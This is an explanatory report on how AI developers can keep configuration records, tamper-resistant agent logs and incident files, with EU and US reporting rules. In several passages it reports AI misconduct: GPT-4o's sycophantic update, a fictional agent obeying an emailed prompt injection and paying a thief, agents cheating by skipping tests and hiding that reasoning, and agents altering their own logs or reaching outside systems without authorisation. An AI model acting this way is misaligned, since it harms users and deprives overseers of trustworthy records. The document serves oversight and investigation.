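The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight more than any one worker. The instruction on removals was over 50 pages long and had more exceptions than directions, and staff had failed to follow it properly for at least ten years. The one team member who usually opened door plugs was on leave. A review of Boeing's production system found removal records for 62 earlier openings or removals, so some staff did follow the procedure, but the review could not find openings that nobody had recorded.

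GM recorded its change where the investigators did not look, and Boeing's staff did not record theirs at all. An AI developer can prevent both failures more easily than a factory can, because release software can calculate a new identifier whenever anything changes and block any change that has no record.

### What can change a model's behaviour

People refer to a chatbot's model by one name, but its answers depend on several components that the developer can change separately. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list training data, training methods, system prompts, surrounding code and tools among the possible causes of harmful incidents. A usable list for version records is this:

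| Component | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training, using customers' ratings | Model agrees with people too readily |
| System prompt | New instruction on a political topic | Model raises the topic in unrelated conversations |
| Safety filters | Higher threshold for blocking a request | More harmful requests get through |
| Tools | Access to web pages | Hidden instructions on a page redirect the model |
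| Surrounding code | Fault in the code that assembles the model's input | Model never receives part of an error message |
| Sampling settings | Higher temperature | Model picks unlikely words more often |

Sampling settings control how the software picks each word from the model's list of candidates. The software makes each candidate's probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 2, the lower-scoring word appears about 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2 per cent of the time at 0.5, although the weights are identical.

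### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

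Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of customers who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

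By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could have talked to the old version, the new version, or the new version with a patched prompt. As with the ignition switch, an investigator could not tell from the name alone which one had given a harmful answer. The time would not be enough either, because during a gradual rollout two people can get different versions at the same moment.

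### Changes to Grok's instructions

Three weeks later Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. The company traced this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had bypassed it.

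xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. This time the company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can see how it has changed.

Publishing prompts helps outsiders, but they may still not see everything the model receives. In July 2025, Grok posted extremist messages on X for about 16 hours. xAI blamed an update to other code for feeding the chatbot outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. A developer therefore needs to record the complete instructions its software assembles,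 not just the file in which staff normally edit the prompt.

### Tying one output to one configuration

The simplest solution is to list every component in a configuration record, calculate a short code from the list, and attach that code to every output. The developer stores the full record only once for each configuration. A fictional example might look like this:

| Record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
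| Output | Number and time | 8144029137; 17 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Output | Configuration code | 9c41e7… |
| Output | Settings changed for this request | Temperature 0.2 |
| Configuration | Weights | Build 41, with hash |
| Configuration | System prompt | Version 118, with hash of the complete text |
| Configuration | Safety filters | Input filter 12; output filter 9; blocking threshold 0.80 |
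| Configuration | Tools | Web search 3.2; code runner 5.0 |
| Configuration | Surrounding code | Revision a83f… |
| Configuration | Default sampling | Temperature 0.7 |
| Configuration | Serving software | Release 22; 8-bit weights |
| Change | Previous configuration | 27d0… |
| Change | What changed, and why | Removed line 14 of the system prompt, which caused needless refusals |
| Change | Tests and approval | Links to results; name of approver; date |

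Each output needs at least the three lines at the top. The developer calculates the code from the seven configuration lines, leaving out the change lines. If the developer restores an earlier configuration exactly, the code returns to its earlier value, which confirms that nothing else changed.

The codes need little storage. A typical code takes up 32 bytes, so a service that produces a billion answers a day would need 32 gigabytes a day. Finding every component that belongs on the list is harder than storing the codes, especially where different teams run the filters, tools and servers.

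The code identifies a configuration but does not guarantee that the answer can be reproduced. The same model may give slightly different results depending on how the servers group requests, because the grouping can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding. A web search can also return different pages the next day. Investigators also need the records of use, including the person's request and the tools' responses.

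A firm that builds on someone else's model has its own prompt, filters and software, so it needs a second configuration record that includes the developer's configuration identifier. It can only keep this record if the developer sends the identifier with each answer. In 2023, OpenAI began returning a "system fingerprint" with some API answers to show when it had changed the underlying setup. Without such an identifier, the firm could spend weeks looking for a fault in its own software after the developer made an unannounced change.

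### What to keep from training

Configuration records show which weights produced an answer. To find out why those weights behave as they do, investigators need records from training.

A data manifest lists every file used in training, with its source, size, cleaning steps and hash. The run settings include the software version, random seeds, data order and learning rate. For later training, they also include each reward signal and its relative weight. The developer should also record any interruptions to the run and any changes staff made by hand.

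Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saves during training. One checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Hourly checkpoints over 90 days would need about 4,300 terabytes, so a developer will normally delete most of them. The most useful checkpoints to keep are the released versions, the ones that staff tested for dangerous abilities, and the starting point of each major training stage.

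These records would let a developer test an explanation such as OpenAI's for the sycophantic update. The developer could return to the checkpoint from before the update, repeat the training without the customer ratings, and measure whether the flattery disappeared. It could do the same for the other changes. With five changes there are 32 possible combinations, so it would probably not test them all, but it would need the starting checkpoint for any clean comparison.

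Cryptographic hashes make it possible to check later whether these files have changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. With a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash. If a developer gives a regulator the hash of its weights on release day, the regulator can confirm three years later that a stored copy is the same file.

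A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. It does not show when the developer first calculated the hash, so someone outside the company should hold a dated copy. It also can't show that the company's servers ran that file, or that the model was trained only on the data listed in the manifest. If a developer left pirated books off the manifest, the hash of the incomplete manifest would still match.

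Staff still have to judge which changes matter, because a hash doesn't measure a change's importance. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but not the model's answers, while one new sentence in a system prompt can greatly change the model's behaviour.

### When the Code requires an updated Model Report

The EU leaves much of this judgement to developers. Because further training by the original developer does not create a new model under the Commission's guidelines, one model may go through dozens of versions under the same legal identity. Measure 7.6 in the Code's safety and security chapter requires an updated Model Report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The examples are:

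- a condition that the developer said would invalidate its justification has occurred;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- people are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different systems;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
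- new evidence or better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change, but it need not repeat earlier work that is still valid. For other triggers, the Code allows a reasonable time. The developer must normally give the AI Office access to the report within five business days after confirming the update.

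Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as at least as safe as one already assessed.

Each updated report needs a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the report changed. Because the changelog only covers changes to the report, a developer could edit its system prompt 20 times between two reports and list none of the edits, as long as it did not think the edits undermined its justification.

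The two 2025 incidents happened before the Code was published, but they show the difficulty. OpenAI's tests looked good, so it might not have had reasonable grounds to update a report before releasing GPT-4o's new version. Afterwards, it would have had to consider whether the model's flattery affected the risk of large-scale manipulation. At xAI, the people responsible for the report apparently did not know about the prompt change when it went live. A complete internal change log would cover both cases, because staff would record each change without first deciding whether it was dangerous.

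### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law can allow frequent updates without a new application for each one. Since December 2022, federal law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The maker could release the new version only if it still found at least 94 per cent of cases in a fixed test set and did no worse for any group of patients. The plan would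 not cover using the software to look for cancer.

This approach suits small, repeated changes to foundation models. A developer could agree on limits for prompt edits, filter updates and narrow training, and list the tests that every new version must pass. OpenAI's late-night prompt patch was sensible, and a plan could allow such emergency fixes at once if staff completed the record within a day.

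A plan works less well for broad training updates. The X-ray software has one task and a clear measure of success, while a foundation model can change in ways that none of the planned tests measure. The April update to GPT-4o would probably have satisfied a plan based on OpenAI's tests at the time, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. A better plan would also let expert testers stop a release and require them to record their doubts. The plan should still exclude new tools, large increases in computing power and major training runs.

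The plan must also prevent small changes from adding up. Suppose each update may raise the share of harmful requests the model fulfills by up to half a percentage point over the previous version. With an update every two weeks, the share could rise 13 points in a year without breaking that limit. The developer should therefore compare every update with the version in its last full risk assessment.

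The EU does not approve foundation models before sale, so the AI Office has no approval to attach such a plan to. A developer could still include one in its Model Report and explain which changes its existing risk assessment covers. The AI Office could then compare the plan with the change log. That would give it a firmer basis for objecting than the Code's "reasonable grounds" test, though the developer would have set the plan's limits.

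## Operating logs and how far they can be trusted

An operating log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced. Software writes each entry while the system runs, before anyone knows whether the entry will matter. A person writes an incident report afterwards, choosing what to include and explaining what probably happened. A configuration record identifies which version of a model gave a harmful answer, but investigators need the log to find out what that version received and what it did next.

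### Flight recorders

The flight data recorder on a large airliner stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls, while the cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation and other cockpit sounds.

Regulators specify what a flight data recorder must measure. US rules list 88 items for newer airliners and set the accuracy and sampling rate for each. An airline therefore can't leave out rudder data just because it never expected the rudder to cause trouble, and investigators know what data the recorder should contain before they open it.

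An aircraft's flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder both record over their oldest material. Data recorders hold at least 25 hours, but for many years voice recorders had to hold only two. After the door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, nobody switched off the voice recorder once the aircraft had landed, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. In 2024, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour voice recorders. The EU already required them on new large aircraft.

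A flight recorder's memory has to survive a crash, so the usual specification requires it to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C.

The law also limits what officials may do with the recordings. US accident investigators may publish a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit recording but not the audio, and the aviation regulator does not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. Without such limits, pilots would have good reason to object to being recorded constantly.

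An AI log requires the same four decisions, but the first is harder because a model's inputs and outputs can be any text, whereas an aircraft has a known set of controls. A regulator could still specify the kinds of event that the log must cover, such as every call to an outside tool, without predicting what each entry will contain.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, so they will not take effect before December 2027. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to show when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and that help the provider to monitor it after sale and the deployer to monitor it in use.

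The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant.

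Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The provider's instructions must also explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

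None of these articles binds the developer of a foundation model as such, which can leave a gap in the record. Suppose an employer sorts job applications with a software firm's product that calls a developer's model over the internet. The software firm is the provider of the high-risk system and can log each application and the ranking returned. But records of the model's reasoning and its safety filters' results may exist only on the developer's servers. The firm doesn't control those records, and the developer is not the provider of the high-risk system, so Articles 19 and 26 may not require anyone to keep them.

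Article 25 partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than foundation models. The software firm could use the agreement to ask for configuration codes and stored reasoning, though a small firm may have little bargaining power with a large developer.

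A developer's own duty to log comes mainly from the Code of Practice and applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must monitor these models after release, and Measure 3.5 of the Code gives examples of how, including privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs and monitoring reasoning that users cannot see. These are only examples, so a signatory could rely more on user feedback and rewards for people who report faults.

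The Code's drafters clearly expected developers to keep records in advance. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer hears of it. But the Code has no list of log fields like the 88 items for airliners, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires operating logs.

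### The ISO/IEC logging standard

Two technical standards should provide the detail that the AI Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it.

The international draft went to a vote between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. The European draft had only just gone out for comment by then, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British copy to 28 May. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German catalogue entry, dates the international standard to 2026 but still lists the German version as a project.

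Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European standard links it to the AI Act's requirements. Only the European standard can give a provider the presumption of compliance, and only once the EU has officially recognised it.

*EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, routine operation, automated checks and human intervention each trigger logging. Entries record timestamps, the component involved, errors and how the system handled them (including retries, fallbacks and recovery), and, where privacy permits, the user. The draft also includes an optional sample data structure.

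Flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to cover both a factory camera and a chatbot, but two companies could follow it and produce logs that an investigator cannot easily compare. The standard's emphasis on errors suits conventional software better than AI agents. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the email software reports success, so there is no error code to log.

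StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* notes that the standard is designed for use with a risk management system. A provider's risk file is therefore a sensible basis for choosing which events to log. For each hazard in the file, the log should contain whatever someone would need to recognise that hazard in practice.

### What an agent's log should hold

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. An agent's decisive mistake may come dozens of steps before the harm, whereas a chatbot's mistake may be visible in a single question and answer.

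Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to distinguish between causes that include faults in the system's components, the agent's circumstances (such as an unclear request or a malicious web page) and errors in carrying out the task (the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or acts incorrectly). They recommend that developers and deployers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, because investigators can use each record to rule out different causes.

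Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They add several items that matter most when someone has tampered with the agent, including everything it read from or wrote to its memory and the chain of people and agents that passed the task along. A log that follows both papers would contain at least these fields:

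| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | Timestamp, session, anonymised user, model and configuration |
| Inputs | System prompt, user's request, and all outside material the model received |
| Reasoning text | Everything the model wrote while working towards an answer |
| Outputs | Answers to the user and messages to other agents |
| Tool calls | Tool and version, exact request, exact response |
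| Memory | Each item read or written, and where it came from |
| Authority | Who started the task, who passed it on, and whose permissions the agent used |
| Human control | What the agent could do alone, and what a person approved |

Pustozerova and colleagues separate what an agent's design allows from what happened when it ran. An agent may have access to 30 tools and use two of them. A company may require a person to approve every payment, but if that person approves them all without looking, the agent has much more freedom than the design suggests.

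They also recommend recording the authentication tokens that an agent uses to access other services. Storing working tokens in a log is dangerous because a thief who copies the log could use them. A safer entry would identify the token without containing it.

### One wrong payment, traced through a log

A fictional building company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On 3 November the agent sends €48,000 to a thief instead of to Hartmann Timber. The relevant log entries are:

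| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October, 10:17:52 | Memory write | New bank account for Hartmann, ending 7731; source: an email from outside the company |
| 3 November, 14:02:10 | Request | An employee, Keller, asks for this week's invoices to be paid |
| 14:02:14 | Memory read | Hartmann's account ends in 7731 |
| 14:02:19 | Tool call | Opens Hartmann's invoice, which gives an account ending in 2204 |
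| 14:02:31 | Reasoning text | Hartmann has changed banks, so the number on the invoice is out of date |
| 14:02:40 | Tool call | Requests a payment of €48,000 to the account ending in 7731 |
| 14:03:05 | Approval | Keller clicks "approve" |
| 14:03:06 | Tool response | The bank confirms the payment |

An investigator can see from the November entries that the agent noticed two account numbers and trusted its memory over the invoice. The October entry leads to the email that put the false number in that memory. The email contained hidden instructions, which the agent followed by saving the thief's account number. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

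Without knowing the source of the memory entry, the company could not determine the cause. The thief might have telephoned an employee, who gave the agent the new number in good faith. The agent might have confused Hartmann with another supplier. Or an outsider might have planted the number by email. The November entries would look the same in all three cases, but the company would need to train its staff in the first, improve the agent's memory software in the second and block hidden instructions in the third.

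Other missing fields would leave other questions open:

| Missing field | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Full text of the invoice | Did the thief also alter the invoice? |
| Reasoning text | Did the agent notice that the numbers differed? |
| Approval screen as Keller saw it | Could Keller have spotted the change? |
| Permissions used | Did the agent act with Keller's rights or its own? |
| Configuration code | Had a recent update made the agent more trusting? |

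Keller approved the payment after 25 seconds. If the screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, even a careful check would not have revealed the false account. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ordinary system logs miss failures like this, where people and software misunderstand who is supposed to check what. For risky decisions, the log should therefore record what the person saw as well as which button they clicked.

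In 2025 researchers reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues found that the public information did not fully establish its cause. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway. To tell which, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text. They would also need the records of Microsoft's fix to judge whether it addressed the actual cause.

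### Data integrity rules from drug manufacture

A complete log is still of little use if someone could have changed it. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a laboratory under pressure to release a batch may be tempted to delete a failed test and keep the one that passed. The FDA expects manufacturers' data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which the industry shortens to ALCOA. Each of the five principles has an equivalent for model logs:

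| Principle | In a drug laboratory | In a model log |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Each analyst has a personal login | Each entry identifies the user, agent, configuration and permissions |
| Legible | An inspector can read and understand the record years later | The developer keeps the software and definitions needed to read the entry |
| Contemporaneous | The analyst records a weight on weighing the sample | The software writes the entry as the event happens |
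| Original | The laboratory keeps the instrument's raw data | The log holds the full text, not another model's summary of it |
| Accurate | The record includes failed tests and matches the instrument | The log includes failed attempts and matches the tools' own records |

Making a log legible takes work. An agent that operates a web browser produces entries such as a click at a certain point on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues note that such entries mean little on their own, and that a useful log would record that the agent clicked the "approve" button. The software has to translate the entry while the page is still open, because the page may change later. It should also keep the raw entry in case the translation is wrong.

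The order of events can also be difficult to establish from timestamps, because an agent's components may run on different machines whose clocks differ. If one clock is two seconds fast, an action can appear to come before the instruction that caused it. Numbering the steps within each task avoids most of this confusion.

The FDA has additional rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997. They require secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when a person creates, changes or deletes an entry. A change must not hide the earlier information. If an analyst corrects a tablet's strength from 96.1 to 98.4 per cent, the inspector must still be able to see 96.1. The manufacturer has to keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA review and copy it.

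A developer can follow the same rule by adding corrections to a log as new entries and never editing old ones. If privacy law requires it to erase someone's data, it can record when and why it did so.

FDA guidance from 2018 also recommends that the people responsible for a record's content should not have the administrator rights needed to alter files and settings. For a model log, that would rule out giving those rights to the team that builds the agent, and the agent should not have them either.

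### Writing the log where the agent cannot reach it

Unlike a laboratory balance, which cannot change the weights it has recorded, an AI agent with access to a computer's files may be able to edit or delete the record of its own conduct. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent could do this if someone programmed or compromised it to hide malicious activity. They also mention recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, the best known being the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026, investigators found some altered transcripts.

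Aviation has had a comparable problem with people. In December 1997, SilkAir Flight 185 crashed in Indonesia, killing all 104 people aboard. The voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the final dive, and the data recorder shortly before it. Indonesia's investigators could not determine the cause, but American investigators thought the evidence pointed to deliberate action by a pilot. The recorders were armoured, but a pilot could have cut their power from the cockpit.

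The software that writes an agent's log should run outside the agent's control. The safest arrangement is to send all the agent's messages and tool calls through a separate program, often called a gateway, that records each request before passing it on. The gateway sends its entries to a storage service where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. The agent has no password for either system. If the log fails, the gateway stops passing on risky requests, so the agent cannot get them through unrecorded by disabling the log.

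This fits a broader principle that Pustozerova and colleagues take from security research, which is to treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules in the system around it. The principle applies even if the model has no bad intentions, because an agent that clears old files to free up disk space could destroy the same evidence by accident.

Hashes can reveal tampering by people who do have access. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's content and the previous hash:

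hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, altering one entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all to hide the change, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. Anyone can then recalculate the hashes and compare the result with the outside copy.

The hash chain protects only entries that are in the log. If the agent makes a payment without going through the gateway, the log will have no entry for it and the hashes will still match. Comparing the log with the bank's records would expose the gap. If the bank lists 41 payments and the log lists 40, someone has to identify the payment missing from the log.

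Secure storage also doesn't make a log's contents true. An attacker who knows what the log covers may choose actions that look ordinary in it. Companies also increasingly use AI to read logs and draft incident reports, which gives attackers another target. For these reasons, an agent's own account of what it did should never replace the gateway's record.

### Volume and cost

A complete log can become very large, mainly because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each of 200 steps adds 2,000 more. A token is a short piece of text, about four bytes long. If the software stores everything the model reads at each step, the log holds 42.2 million tokens, or about 170 megabytes. If the software stores the instructions once and then only the new text from each step, the log holds 410,000 tokens, or about 1.6 megabytes, roughly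 a hundredth of the size.

For a service that handles a million such tasks a day, the smaller log comes to 1.6 terabytes a day. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, storing the latest 30 days would cost around $1,000 a month, which is very little for a large developer. If a browser agent also saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot at each step, the same million tasks produce another 100 terabytes a day and add about $60,000 to the monthly bill.

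The compact method can fail when a task grows too long for the model, because the surrounding software often shortens or summarises the earlier steps. An investigator who simply adds the new pieces together would then reconstruct a text that the model never received. The log therefore has to record each cut and what replaced it.

Storage is therefore a weaker objection to logging than developers might suggest, at least for text. The larger difficulties are protecting the log and finding anything in it. A full agent log may contain medical details, trade secrets and private messages, so a single break-in could do more harm than many of the incidents the log was meant to explain. Ezell and colleagues note that some approved business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing, which makes a full investigation impossible. Pustozerova and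 colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes efficient, tamper-resistant storage and deciding how much activity before and after an incident a log needs to cover.

### Reasoning text as evidence

The reasoning text is often the most informative part of an agent's log and also the least reliable. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Without the reasoning text, the agent's final output would have been much harder to interpret.

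But a model's explanation may not reflect what it computed. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and others, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but they justified their choices with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. Models have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows why a plausible explanation does not prove how a model reached its answer.

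Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that heavily penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer used the reasoning text as a training target, and only the training records will show this. Some developers also keep the original reasoning and give customers only a summary, so the summary may be all that a deployer's log contains.

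Tool calls are stronger evidence, because investigators can check them against other companies' records. In the Hartmann case, the bank can confirm the payment, the amount and the account, but no outside party can confirm why the agent relied on its memory instead of the invoice.

Investigators can still test the agent's explanation if the log contains the complete inputs and the developer has kept the agent's configuration. They could rerun the task with a simulated bank, 100 times with the false memory entry and 100 times without it. If the agent pays the thief 90 times with the entry and never without it, the entry caused the payment, whatever the reasoning text said. If it pays the thief about as often either way, the explanation in the log was wrong, and the investigators should look for another source of the account number.

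## The incident file and the incident report

An incident file covers one event, whereas an operating log covers everything a system does and goes mostly unread. The maker opens the incident file when someone reports a problem, adds what it learns, and writes down what it decided and why. If the law requires a report to the authorities, staff write it from this file.

### One complaint about an infusion pump

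Suppose a nurse in Ohio calls a pump manufacturer on Monday 2 March 2026 to report that one of its pumps delivered morphine at ten times the prescribed rate. The pump's maximum rate for morphine should have blocked this. The patient, a 61-year-old man, stopped breathing. Doctors revived him and moved him to intensive care.

The employee who takes the call records the date, the nurse's name, the pump's identifier and what happened. The call counts as a complaint even if the nurse only wants a replacement. The date matters because US law generally treats a manufacturer as aware of a reportable injury once any employee knows of it, so a month's delay in customer service doesn't give the company more time to report it.

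The complaint gets a number and goes to a reviewer, who decides whether the injury is serious. Under the US rules, an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The reviewer only has to find that the pump may have caused or contributed to the injury, not that it was at fault.

Investigators ask the hospital for the pump, read its log, and find that a software update removed the limit for one strength of morphine. They also look for similar complaints. The manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days, in this case by 1 April. Once it knows that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, it must report within five working days. If the injury had happened in Germany, EU law would have allowed ten days, because the patient's health deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly.

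The first report can be incomplete, and the manufacturer adds to it later. The manufacturer closes the incident file when a named person has accepted the explanation, the repair and the evidence that the repair works.

The US rule 21 CFR 803.18 specifies what the event file must contain. The manufacturer must keep the information it has about the event, or references to where that information is, along with copies of everything it sent to the FDA or others and the FDA's electronic acknowledgements. It must also keep "all documentation of your deliberations" on whether the event was reportable, so a decision not to report is documented as clearly as a decision to report. If the manufacturer left out or could not obtain information that the report required, it must explain why.

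The nurse might also call the company that makes the morphine. Drug companies consider a case report valid if it has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected adverse reaction. The report doesn't need the patient's name, because an age, a sex or a set of initials is enough. If an element is missing, the company keeps the information and tries to obtain the rest. Without a patient and a reporter, nobody could tell whether two reports described different people or the same person.

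In the EU, the drug company must report any serious suspected reaction within 15 days and a non-serious one within 90. The US deadline is also 15 days, but only for reactions that are both serious and unexpected. Morphine's label already warns that the drug can stop a patient's breathing, so in the US the company could leave that reaction for its next periodic report.

A chatbot case could use the same four elements, with the model in place of the medicine. The model would be the hardest of the four to identify. The reporter would need to supply the time and the account, and the developer would have to find the configuration code.

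### Complaints, adverse events, serious incidents and near misses

A complaint is any allegation that a product is deficient, such as a report of a cracked screen. An adverse event is harm that follows use of the product, whether or not the product caused it. A serious incident is one grave enough that the law requires a report. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The nurse's call was a complaint about an adverse event that was also a serious incident.

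Suppose instead that she had noticed the wrong rate after ten seconds and stopped the pump. The patient would have been unharmed, but the manufacturer would probably still have had to report the malfunction. EU device law counts an event as a serious incident if it led, or "might have led or might lead", to death or serious harm. US law requires manufacturers to report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

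The AI Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), has no such wording and covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. A device maker may have to report a near miss, but an AI developer usually does not.

### What AI law requires

| Law | Event that the developer must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident: leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
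| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident: (a) unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights that results in death or injury; (b) harm from a catastrophic risk; (c) loss of control that causes death or injury; (d) a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
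| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours |

In the EU the duty applies only to models with systemic risk. DLA Piper notes that the Act's definition of a serious incident contains many undefined or vague terms. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes foundation models.

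The Code supplies most of the detail. According to the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report if it has established that the model led to the harm, or suspects so "with reasonable likelihood". Three of the four deadlines match the EU's Medical Device Regulation:

| Harm under the Code | Code | Medical Device Regulation |
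|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days, for a serious threat to public health |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No equivalent |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days; also for unanticipated serious deterioration in health |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | 15 days for other serious incidents |
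| Updates while the incident is unresolved | At least every four weeks | No fixed interval |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | After the investigation, with no fixed deadline |

The AI Act has the same three periods for high-risk systems, so the Code's drafters probably took them from there. Under device law, a device maker that is unsure whether an event is reportable must report it anyway, within the normal time. The drafters did not adopt this useful rule.

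The Commission issued a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The law firm network act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect the template to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

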